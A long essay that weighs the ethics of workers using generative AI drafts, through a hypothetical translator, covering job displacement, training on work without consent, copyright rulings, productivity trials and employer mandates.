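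The medical example makes it less obvious that those duties would require her to refuse. Doctors' duty to resist commercial pressure exists mainly to protect patients, not doctors' incomes. A translator's professional duties are likewise owed first to clients and readers. If the drafts are poor, she has a professional reason to reject them that is unrelated to jobs. If they are good and she corrects them well, clients get an accurate manual for less money, and her duty to them may even favour using the drafts.

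Any duty Judit has to her colleagues must come from somewhere else, most plausibly from what they have done for her. Perhaps older translators trained her without charge, gave her their glossaries, and turned down bad rates so that clients got used to paying decent ones. If she has accepted all that, it would be shabby to help undercut them for a few free afternoons. This gives her a stronger reason to abstain than a programmer has when translating a menu with the same software. It is also stronger than her reason to abstain on behalf of the typists, whom she never met. But she owes this gratitude to particular people, and it would be strange if it required her to lose her flat.

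## Does it matter that the tools were trained on colleagues' work without consent?

Suppose nobody loses a job or any pay because of the drafts. Some of Judit's colleagues might still object, because the developer trained the system on millions of published translations, including theirs, without asking the translators. On this version of the complicity objection, Judit is at fault for profiting from a wrong already done to members of her profession, even if she doesn't make anything worse.

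Nothing she does today can change what a developer copied years ago, but that alone isn't enough for the no-difference reply to succeed. It is wrong to keep a stolen bicycle even though the theft is in the past, because the owner could have it back. For this comparison to count against her, the objector has to show that the training wronged translators and that using the drafts is enough like keeping the bicycle.

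Some of the copied translations may be Judit's own, in which case she is a victim as well as a beneficiary. She could forgive the developer for copying her work, but not on her colleagues' behalf.

### What kind of theft?

In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) defends protesting artists' charge that image generators such as Midjourney involve theft. Developers train these generators on pictures and captions that software gathers from the web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, has nearly 5 billion of these pairs. Goetze asks what the artists could mean by "theft".

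Training an image generator on artists' pictures isn't literally stealing them, because the artists still have them. Some cases do fit plagiarism, which means taking credit for someone else's work. Image generators occasionally reproduce a picture from their training data. Users of Stable Diffusion also found that they could get good fantasy scenes by adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist, to their prompts, and he says interest in his commissioned work then fell. But near-copies are uncommon, and a person who doesn't imitate anyone's style isn't plagiarising anyone. So plagiarism isn't grounds for calling every use of a generator theft.

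Goetze therefore treats the training as theft of labour, using an argument from the 17th-century philosopher John Locke. On this argument, people own themselves, so they own their labour and whatever they make with it from materials they are entitled to use. Artists work with ideas, stories and techniques that belong to nobody, so the finished picture is theirs. A developer who takes it to build a model is like a baker who makes a cake with stolen grain. The baker has done real work but had no right to the grain. This differs from exploitation in Marx's sense, where employers pay workers less than their labour is worth, because these artists never worked for the developers.

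Artists whose pictures are used to train AI still have those pictures, unlike a farmer whose grain is stolen. Goetze argues that the training can still be theft, because the wrong lies in using what belongs to other people without their consent, whether or not they lose it. The objection to using AI tools relies on this sense of theft.

The charge of theft fits some workers' cases better than others. An illustrator who posts her own drawings has a clear claim to them. But if Judit sold all the rights in her manuals to the agency, and the agency licensed them to the developer, the developer had the owner's consent. Nobody asked Judit, but her complaint is then more about her contract than about theft.

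### Why isn't it just learning?

Judit learned her trade partly by reading other people's translations without asking them, as other translators do, so if learning from published work is theft, they have all committed it.

Goetze's first answer is that people share work under norms about its use. Artists expect other artists to learn from what they post, and they generally welcome it. Until recently, most didn't know that companies were collecting their work to train models. Similarly, people may be glad to tell their Facebook friends about their lives without wanting advertisers to use the information. Anyone who wants to use what people share in a way the norms don't allow has to ask them.

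This is convincing for work that people published before they had heard of generative AI. It is less clear for a translation that someone posts today, knowing that developers may copy it. Knowing about a practice isn't the same as agreeing to it, but norms change, and this one could change just because companies ignored it for long enough.

Taylor and colleagues mention fan fiction writers who have resisted that by taking down their public work, and others who write sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data. Fan fiction borrows other authors' characters, so it would be awkward for these writers to rely on strict ownership. They can more consistently argue that fans accept borrowing from one another but never accepted mass copying by companies.

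Goetze's second answer is about fairness. Locke thought people could take things from the commons only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture doesn't use it up, but Goetze argues that image generators take away artists' opportunities to earn a living, while the benefits go to companies that are already rich. A generator draws on hundreds of millions of images and produces new ones much faster than a human artist, who can study only a limited number of works.

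It may well be unfair for AI tools to displace the people whose work they were trained on, but displacement isn't theft. A translator who had read every manual in print and worked a hundred times as fast as anyone else would ruin her competitors, but nobody would accuse her of stealing from them. The charge of theft therefore has to rest on the lack of consent.

In a left-wing essay on the site Red Sails, Clarissou criticises the idea that artists have an inalienable right to keep their output as private property. If no such right exists, Goetze's Lockean argument fails, and much of the moral case for copyright may fail too. The appeal to consent might still hold. Goetze takes an example from Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who point out that it is wrong to copy someone's notes in secret, however much good the copy might do. That seems right whether or not the notes are property. But an objector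 who relies on this example accuses developers of something closer to disrespect than theft.

### What creative workers asked for

Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues' *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) is based on Zoom interviews of about an hour each with seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. Twelve of the 20 were employees and eight were freelancers. The researchers found them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, so we can't infer from the sample what proportion of all creative workers hold a given view.

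They asked about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often demand together. All 20 wanted compensation if developers trained models on their work, and almost all wanted to be asked first. Some wanted credit, but others thought they weren't famous enough for it to matter, or didn't want their names attached to whatever a model might produce. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his work.

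Employees were more relaxed than freelancers. Many thought their salary was enough payment while they worked for a company, but wanted more if it kept using their work after they left. Several cared much more about personal projects than about what they made for an employer. Some doubted that an employee's consent would mean much. One programmer said of his company that "we can't really tell them they can't use our code".

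The interviews show what these workers would consider fair, but they don't prove that developers wronged them by doing otherwise. They do suggest that consent means little if workers risk unemployment by refusing. Almost all the participants thought at the time that AI wasn't yet good enough to replace them, so they might set stricter terms now.

### What US courts have decided

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) explains that American courts haven't settled whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work. The dispute is about fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training was fair use, although one said that such copying would often be illegal. *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (EconoTimes) reports that both judges limited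 their decisions to the evidence in those cases.

The first appeal ruling on the question came on 29 September 2026, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence had used material derived from summaries in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing search tool. The court rejected its fair use defence but distinguished the tool from generative AI. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, that the reasoning still threatens generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. A major case against OpenAI is still pending in New York. Esfandiari (2026) reports in *OpenAI Touts Briefs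 Backing Fair Use for AI Training* that the company has publicised 20 filings that support its side.

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a judge approved on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and rights holders had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The money is for pirated books that Anthropic downloaded and copied. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that companies could train on books they bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

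Anthropic has represented that neither of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it released commercially, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). News reports often say otherwise, that the company trained Claude on the pirated copies. If Anthropic's statement is true, someone who uses Claude at work isn't using a model trained on those copies, though Anthropic may have trained it on other work without the authors' consent.

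Court rulings on training wouldn't settle the moral question. Goetze notes that the US Supreme Court rejected labour as a basis for copyright in 1991, so a court could find training lawful without addressing the argument about stolen labour. A ruling against the AI companies wouldn't answer Clarissou's doubts about property either.

### What do people owe when they benefit from a wrong?

Suppose the training did wrong Judit's colleagues. She didn't do it, so why should she owe them anything?

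In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt imagines coming home from holiday to find his hedge cut into the shape of a peacock. His neighbour had paid a gardener £1,000 to cut her hedge, but an enemy of hers switched the instructions. Butt had meant to spend £1,000 on the same thing but had forgotten to post the letter. He thinks that he himself should give his neighbour the money if her enemy can't pay, although he admits that audiences are sharply divided. He argues that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong and then refuse to give up what you gained from it, when giving it up would help the victim and leave you no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

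Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that this reasoning implies too much, according to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*. It would also mean that victims who turn down repayment undermine their own condemnation of the injustice. He concludes that defenders of the duty must explain it another way or give it up.

Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, argue that people who innocently benefit from wrongdoing owe the victims something only if keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. If Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan should return it even though she knew nothing about the theft, because John goes without his car for as long as she keeps it. But if two people meet in a café while fleeing a terrorist's bomb and then make a fortune in business together, they have no special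 debt to the injured, because their profits don't prolong anybody's injuries.

They also think this can happen when the victims have no claim to any particular thing. In their example, a law firm makes it harder for women to win promotion. No woman had a claim to a given senior post, but the men who were promoted gained from a practice that violated the women's claims. Those men owe the women something until the firm puts matters right.

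Judit's case is closest to the law firm case. None of her colleagues is entitled to the 15 minutes she saved on a manual. But if translators were entitled to a say in how developers used their work, she benefits from a practice that denied them that say, and nobody has yet remedied this. On Barry and Wiens's account, she would then have a duty to compensate her colleagues or to help reform the practice.

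#### Paying, campaigning or abstaining

That differs from a duty to refuse the drafts. John gets his car back when Susan returns it, but Judit's colleagues get nothing if she leaves a draft unopened. Butt's principle has the same limit, since he doesn't claim that benefiting from an injustice is wrong when giving up the benefit would do nothing to repair it. So these arguments support paying or campaigning better than they support abstaining.

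Working out a payment to each person whose work was copied would be absurd. If the drafts save Judit €2,000 worth of time a year, and the developer copied the work of a million people, each would get a fifth of a cent. She could more sensibly pay into a fund for translators. Robert Goodin goes further and proposes returning tainted benefits to society's general pool, according to *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*.

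She can also reasonably say that the developer should pay first. Butt thinks beneficiaries have to step in when the wrongdoer can't pay, but a company that can fund a $1.5 billion settlement can pay. Her excuse is weaker if nobody can make the developer do so.

#### Benefiting on purpose

Unlike Susan and the owner of the hedge, Judit chooses her benefit every time she opens a draft. She has also heard the allegations. Barry and Wiens say that people who even suspect something is wrong with a gift can't later defend keeping it by saying they had built their plans around it.

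Avia Pasternak thinks that people who voluntarily benefit from wrongdoing owe more than innocent beneficiaries, because we have a duty not to take advantage of wrongdoing at others' expense. In *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, Unterreiner finds that duty too broad. He imagines a director whose patriotic film about hunting terrorists makes far more money because a real attack happens just before its release. The director could have avoided the profit, but it seems odd to demand it from him. Unterreiner thinks that what people owe depends on why they chose to benefit, and that using an injustice as a means to one's own ends is particularly bad.

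Judit probably doesn't do that. The drafts would be just as useful to her if every translator had agreed to the training, so she gains nothing from the lack of consent itself. Her manager might, though. If he turns down a licensed system because a rival is cheaper, and the rival is cheaper because its developer paid no translators, he is using that wrong to save money.

### Paying for the next model

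Someone who buys a stolen bicycle also gives the thief a reason to steal another. Whether Judit does something similar depends on how the agency gets its drafts. If it downloaded a free model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may earn nothing from her work, and she benefits only from past copying. If the agency pays for every page, some of the money may help train the next model on more work that nobody agreed to share.

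Helping to pay for the next model gives Judit a better reason to abstain than the past wrong does, because abstaining at least withholds some money. But this argument is about contributing to a future harm, so the no-difference reply applies again. The fees for one translator's pages are a tiny part of a developer's revenue, even if, as Bowman concedes, usage figures may also attract investment. The agency's contract for all 100 translators matters considerably more, especially if it lets the developer train on the corrected drafts, because Judit would then be improving the system with every correction.

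The strength of this reason depends on what the developer does now. It largely disappears if a company that once copied work without permission has started to buy licences, but it remains if the company has only paid for its earlier copying and still copies without permission.

### Would a licensed tool be all right?

Finlay points out that OpenAI has called it impossible to create its tools without copyrighted material. If that is true, developers need the material, but they could still ask and pay for it. Some of the designers Kyi and colleagues interviewed already preferred tools such as Adobe Firefly, which Adobe trained on licensed or public domain images.

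Later compensation can also make it permissible to keep the proceeds of a wrong. In another of Barry and Wiens's cases, Bill sells John's car, gives the money to Susan and later compensates John in full, so Susan may keep the money. The Anthropic settlement provides only partial compensation. It covers past copying of listed books, and leaves authors free to sue over other books, future conduct and anything the models produce. It also doesn't compensate the illustrators and web writers whose work other developers used.

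Suppose Judit's agency switches to a system that is just as fast, but whose developer got every translator's consent and paid each of them €3,000. If the agency then drops its promise and cuts ten posts, a translator who loses €20,000 before finding equally good work is still €17,000 worse off. Goetze accepts that royalties wouldn't remove the unfairness, because they wouldn't change the speed and scale at which the models work.

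The people paid for their work may not be the people who lose jobs, either. A translator about to retire can sell developers 30 years of translations and leave. A graduate whom an agency would otherwise have hired has no translations to sell, so developers don't need her permission.

Judit therefore has a decent reason to prefer a licensed tool if she has the choice, but a licence doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to the drafts because of job losses. For some workers, complaints about consent and job losses are hard to separate. One programmer told Kyi and colleagues that he was fairly comfortable with developers using his code while the tools were weak, but would be much more reluctant once the tools could threaten his job prospects. Kyi and colleagues recommend that companies ask for consent again as the technology advances, and a single payment for past work doesn't meet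 that recommendation.

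## Can using AI at work be morally neutral, or even good?

Most people who use AI at work don't think they need an excuse. Some believe their use harms nobody. Others accept that it may do a little harm but think the benefits outweigh it, and some would say that refusing to use it would let patients or clients down. Evidence for one of these beliefs can count against another. A trial in which AI made translators faster would support the claim that using it does good. But Judit's agency cuts posts because its translators get faster, so the same trial would weaken the claim that using AI drafts there harms nobody.

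### Use that harms nobody

The claim that a use is harmless is stronger than the no-difference reply, because it means the use would hurt nobody even if everyone in the worker's position did the same.

Some uses probably meet that standard. Suppose Judit volunteers on Thursday evenings at a tenants' charity that has no money for translators. AI drafts let her translate 12 letters instead of four. No translator loses a fee, because the charity couldn't have hired one. The agency's use would also be harmless if it had a long backlog of orders and kept everyone on. But it's easy to mistake a client who would rather not pay for one who can't. If the charity used to pay a freelancer for urgent letters and now leaves them for Judit, the freelancer has lost work.

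People also say AI is only a tool, and that tools are neither good nor bad. Bowman comes close to this when he blames the industry for the harms and says the ethics of using a model depend on whether the particular use does harm. That's a reason to look at each use separately. It doesn't make correcting drafts at the agency as innocent as translating the tenants' letters, even if both use the same software.

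### What the trials found

Anyone defending a use of AI that does some harm needs to show a benefit. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 agents, mostly from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the economists could compare changes in output between agents with the assistant and those without it.

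Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about 2 to 2.3. The least skilled agents gained 30%, and those with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Agents who had used the tool seem to have learned something from it, since they stayed faster than before even when it broke down. Managers chose when each agent got access, so this wasn't a randomised trial, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

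The Chinese shopping company Alibaba did randomise access to a similar assistant. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that agents who had it finished chats sooner and got better customer ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, perhaps because these agents spent longer away from each conversation.

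Other results are just as uneven. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of Copilot that Microsoft ran with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but no less time in meetings. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem, and AI helped everyone, especially the less educated. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), AI helped people study a technical subject on average, but those who were bad at questioning and checking it gained little or did worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a problem beyond the model's abilities.

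The evidence is most confusing for programmers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks in early 2025 when they could use AI. In a second trial, which began that August, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because many developers wouldn't join a study that might make them work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

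None of these studies involved translators, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns against generalising from such trials to the wider economy. Still, the studies are strong evidence that AI often helps people do their work. But if translation is at all like customer support, an expert such as Judit may benefit much less from the drafts than a beginner would. She should find out whether they help her before she cites their benefits to justify using them.

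### Doctors' notes and washing-machine diagrams

Some of the most attractive benefits are in medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft clinicians' notes. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes. They also saw about one extra patient a fortnight. Most had chosen to adopt, so they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed.

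Randomised trials of AI scribes have had mixed results. In one trial that Rotenstein and colleagues describe, one company's scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and another company's didn't. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a second trial, in which clinicians saved about 22 minutes a day and felt less exhausted. Clinicians also disagree about how much scribes help. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician was glad to talk to patients without attending to a screen, and another found the scribe "far less time-saving than I had anticipated".

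A doctor who types her own notes takes no work from anyone by switching to an AI scribe. But some clinics employ human scribes, and a doctor who replaces one with AI has the same problem as Judit. She may have a better justification, since a patient with a worrying symptom needs her attention more than a manufacturer needs a cheaper manual.

AI can also give people access to work. Suppose a blind translator has always turned down washing-machine manuals because the text keeps referring to diagrams. An AI system now describes the diagrams to her, so she takes the jobs, some of which would otherwise have gone to sighted colleagues. It would be odd for them to call this a harm to the profession, because they had those jobs to themselves only while the diagrams kept her out. Her case supports using AI to describe diagrams, but it doesn't justify a sighted colleague in using it to draft the whole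 manual.

### When refusing would let somebody down

Suppose a hospital calls Judit for a Hungarian translation of a patient's medication instructions. The patient goes home in an hour, no other translator is free, and she would need two hours to translate them from scratch. With an AI draft, she can finish and check the translation in 40 minutes. She should use the draft, because using AI for one translation has almost no effect on anybody's job, and without the translation the patient might take the wrong dose.

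Bowman's rule against avoidable harm doesn't quite lead to that answer, because he thinks no option is unethical if every option does harm. If using the draft did even slight harm to translators, Judit could apparently refuse to use it and leave the patient to guess, without acting unethically. Most people would think she had got her priorities badly wrong.

It's much harder to show that a whole profession has a duty to use AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly gave an AI system that checked notes to about half of 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but aren't doctors. Expert reviewers thought the officers with the system wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days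 for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no benefit.

One of the clinicians, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the system had helped her catch a child's illness she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She may well be right about that child, but clinicians' impressions aren't a reliable guide to the system's average effect. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same system, every clinician surveyed said it had improved their care.

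The Kenyan trial does support a more modest duty, which is to read a serious warning and ignore it only for a medical reason, not out of loyalty to other clinical officers. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases, and the experts thought that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

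### Who gets the benefit?

Critics of AI at work can accept all these results and still ask who gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no figures on the support agents' pay. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings, and that these might have risen because agents were meeting more targets. The managers also said that companies usually raise the targets when too many people meet them. The company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours. The assistant's developer had given extra weight in training to chats by the best agents, who gained least from using the assistant.

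The scribes may also have helped employers more than they freed up clinicians' evenings. The study found no reduction in after-hours work among clinicians who adopted them, while each adopter's extra appointments brought in about $167 a month. Those appointments presumably helped patients too.

Benefits to clients are more respectable than benefits to shareholders, but they don't compensate the people who lose work. Suppose 2,000 customers each save €15 because of the drafts, and one translator loses €20,000. The customers gain €30,000 in total, so a consequentialist might call that an improvement, but the translator is still €20,000 worse off. Many people who aren't consequentialists would compare her complaint with each customer's separately, and no customer has much of a complaint about paying €15 more for a washing machine. The hospital patient's claim is different because he has a great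 deal at stake himself.

### Protecting your own job

Judit may care less about the general good than about keeping her job. People don't usually have a moral duty to give up their livelihood to spare others a small risk, and an expected loss of a tenth of a job is small compared with the near-certain loss of her own. If she would be dismissed for working slowly, she has a good justification for using the drafts, not just an excuse.

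People often say they use AI to protect themselves when they're only hoping to get ahead. Up to the end of 2024, Danish workers who used chatbots earned no more than similar workers who didn't, so people in most offices didn't need them to keep their jobs at the time. The claim is more convincing from a support agent whose target has gone up because her colleagues all use an AI assistant, since refusing to use it might lose her a bonus worth a third of her income.

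Self-protection also justifies only as much AI use as a worker needs. If Judit has to finish 30 pages a week and can do 27 alone, it justifies using AI drafts for the last three, but not using them to finish 40 and making everyone else look slow to the manager.

### Changing things from inside

Some people use AI partly because they hope to influence how their employer introduces it. They say that managers ignore people who refuse to use it, and that someone who has never used it can't criticise it competently. Bowman thinks he has to use models to understand them and teach others about them. He has also tried to restrict their use at his university, with mixed results.

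His influence seems to come mainly from being a professor with his own laboratory, and ordinary users have less. In the Copilot trial, Dillon and colleagues found that people's employer predicted how often they used the tool about twice as well as their previous working habits did. The average participant used it in 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Having more colleagues with access made almost no difference. This suggests that anyone who wants to change how people use AI should try to influence management, which Judit could also do while refusing to use AI.

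She needs to know what she's talking about, but she could learn a lot without correcting drafts every day for a year. She could run 20 safety warnings through the system, record its mistakes and show them to her manager. Some expert users have more direct influence. A manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that certain contact centres already ask their best agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. These agents shape the tool, but they may also make themselves easier to replace.

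The argument "I can do more good from inside" is easy to abuse because a person can keep making it whatever happens. If the agency ignores Judit this year, she can say she's building credibility for next year while continuing to benefit from her afternoons off. She should be able to name a decision she hopes to change, when she expects to know whether she has succeeded, and what would make her stop. If she persuades the agency to keep two trainee posts it would otherwise have cut, she'll have done more for the profession than most people who refuse to use AI.

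People who refuse to use AI can exaggerate their influence too. *Why I don't use generative AI* admits that its author has neither the persuasive power nor the arguments to change colleagues' minds.

### Making up for the harm

Judit could also use the drafts and try to offset the damage with money, as people do with carbon emissions. Carbon offsetting can work because it doesn't matter whose carbon dioxide stays out of the air. A person who flies and prevents the same amount of emissions elsewhere leaves the climate as it was. Jobs aren't interchangeable in that way. If Judit gives €2,000 to a literacy charity, she does some good, but none of it reaches a dismissed translator.

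A hardship fund for translators comes closer. Suppose the agency cuts one post for every ten adopters, so that each adopter does an expected €2,000 of harm. If all 100 translators adopted and paid that amount into a fund, it could give €20,000 to each of the ten who lost their posts. This would be a form of insurance and would answer much of the objection. If Judit pays alone, her €2,000 covers only a tenth of one person's loss. Paying is still a useful test of her sincerity, because if the drafts aren't worth €2,000 to her, she can hardly claim that they benefit her more than they harm others.

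No fund of this kind would help the graduate the agency never hires, because nobody knows who she is. It's also strange for translators to pay for the cuts while the agency keeps the salaries it saves.

Advocacy is harder to count as compensation. A campaign that Judit would have joined anyway doesn't make up for anything, and one more signature on a petition may achieve as little as one more user of the drafts. A better argument for advocacy is one that *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI* takes from Rieder's book *Catastrophe Ethics*: you don't have to do everything all the time, but that doesn't excuse doing nothing. On this view, Judit might reasonably put her effort into defending trainee posts instead of refusing the drafts, as one of several decent responses to the problem rather than as compensation for using them.

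### Counting harms and benefits by the same rule

Defenders of AI at work often count its benefits more readily than its harms. They say that one person's use puts nobody out of work, but then cite cheaper medicine, better access to information and faster economic growth, which one person's use doesn't produce either. If Judit can ignore the decline of translation because it would happen without her, she can't take credit for economic growth that would also happen without her.

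Suppose Judit translates 1,500 pages a year for a salary of €30,000, and the agency's drafts let her translate 150 more. The value of those extra pages depends on whether the agency has other work to fill the time she saves.

| Expected effect of Judit's use | Orders stay the same | The agency has a backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pages for clients | 0 | 150 |
| Posts lost | 0.1 | 0 |
| Saving on salaries | €3,000 | €0 |

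If orders stay the same, clients get no extra pages, because a colleague would have translated the additional pages Judit completes with AI. The benefit is the €3,000 the agency saves, which it might pass on in lower prices, but that money is a tenth of somebody's salary. If there's a backlog, clients get 150 more pages and nobody loses a post. Judit has to weigh both situations. If she thinks they are equally likely, her use of AI adds an expected 75 pages and eliminates an expected 0.05 posts.

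If someone else would use the drafts in Judit's place, refusing them saves no jobs, but using them also gives clients nothing they wouldn't have got anyway. Her help with the tenants' letters makes a difference if the charity has no other volunteers, but it makes little difference if six people are waiting to take over her Thursday evenings with the same software.

If objectors say that Judit shares in the harm to translators even though she doesn't increase it, she can reply that, by the same reasoning, she also shares in whatever good the drafts do. The objectors could answer that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, as many people believe, but even then the benefits would count for something.

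Neither side can treat an uncertain effect as zero only when that suits them. The Kenyan trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Someone who takes seriously a one in ten chance of causing a colleague to lose their job can't dismiss that estimate because it wasn't statistically significant, and a clinician who cites it should take the risk to the colleague just as seriously.

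## Who is responsible when the employer imposes the tool?

So far Judit has been free to use the drafts or not, but many workers don't have that choice. A mandate is an employer's requirement that staff use AI, either stated outright or built into targets and workloads. If the agency imposes the drafts on Judit, it seems unfair to hold her as responsible as a translator who chose to use them. But she is still the person correcting them, and she usually keeps some control over how she does it.

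### From secret use to dismissal

Some workers use AI without their employer's knowledge or against its rules. Nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of AI to avoid judgement, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of them may be hiding a permitted tool from colleagues who despise it. But a translator who secretly uses a chatbot her agency has banned can't claim that anyone forced her to use it.

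Other employers permit or encourage AI. In August 2026, 49% of US employees said their organisation had brought in AI tools, and 32% used AI at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Only 26% said their employer had communicated a clear AI plan, so many may not know whether their employer allows AI or expects them to use it. In May, 36% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that their manager supported its use.

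Encouragement can be hard to tell from pressure. Bekele (2025), in *Not everyone wants to use AI*, interviewed a human resources worker, "Anna", whose employer doesn't require AI but brings it up in company-wide emails, meetings and talks with senior managers. Bekele also spoke to Noella Williams, who opposes AI because of its environmental impact. Her job was to produce about 15 social media posts a day, and her employer encouraged her to write them with ChatGPT. It never formally required this, but her workload required it in practice. She said "you could only keep up" by using it. She thought the posts did badly anyway, and she lost the job in July 2025.

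Employers and workers may also describe the same policy differently. Ragan's *Amazon's AI push runs into employee friction* reports that Amazon has denied mandating AI, while some of its employees told the Guardian that the company now judges them on how well they adopt it.

Many companies explicitly expect their staff to use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job* (2025) names Shopify, Box and Duolingo among them. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote in a leaked memo that AI use would count in performance reviews, and that teams wanting more resources must first show why AI couldn't do the work. The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Some employers set quotas for AI use in hours or in tokens, the fragments of text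 that AI companies use to measure usage, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

A few employers dismiss people for refusing to use AI. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, replaced 80% of its staff because they resisted AI, and says he would do it again, according to International Business Times UK's *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI* (2026).

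These surveys don't measure how many workers are in each situation. The closest figure comes from SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), in which 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI. "Pressure" could mean anything from a hint to a written warning.

It is also hard to say what usually happens to workers who refuse. Gallup data show that people who don't use AI are significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology, according to Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026). But non-users may be concentrated in jobs that employers were cutting for other reasons, and many may never have refused to use AI.

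### Justified, excused or just less to blame

Pressure from an employer can justify using AI. If the agency would certainly dismiss Judit for refusing, she would lose €20,000 to spare her colleagues an expected loss of €2,000. She may therefore use the drafts, and a colleague who loses a job should complain about the agency rather than about her.

A smaller threat doesn't automatically have this effect. If refusing would only cost Judit a €500 bonus, the money alone doesn't justify imposing a €2,000 loss on other people. If a vague warning from her manager means a 5% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is €1,000. She might reasonably give that risk more weight when her rent is at stake, but her manager's possible displeasure is still less serious than losing her flat.

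De Fine Licht (2026) argues in *AI Workslop* that the moral reason against causing a harm is generally stronger than the reason to produce a benefit of the same size. If so, small threats from an employer justify even less. Even if the bonus were €2,000, Judit couldn't simply set it against her colleagues' loss.

On the other hand, if the agency replaces anyone who refuses, Judit's refusal probably saves no jobs, so even a modest threat might justify her complying. De Fine Licht gives this argument some weight, because he thinks a burden matters less if it would have arisen anyway. He acknowledges that people who believe in strict moral constraints may still think it wrong to contribute to such a harm.

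In other cases pressure provides only an excuse. Suppose the agency's manager orders Judit to send a hospital an unchecked AI draft of a patient's medication instructions within five minutes or be fired. She sends it, and the patient takes a double dose. Sending it was wrong because the danger to the patient mattered more than her job. De Fine Licht likewise thinks that a lawyer can't justify filing unverified AI output to meet a deadline if an invented citation would endanger the client's case. But Judit was frightened and had five minutes to decide, so most people would blame the manager much more than her. If she sent the hospital unchecked drafts every day for a year, fear would excuse her much less, because she would have had time to warn someone.

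Ignorance can also be an excuse. If the agency promised that the drafts wouldn't affect staffing, and Judit had no reason to doubt it, she isn't to blame for helping to cause cuts she couldn't have foreseen. She no longer has that excuse once the agency has cut the first jobs.

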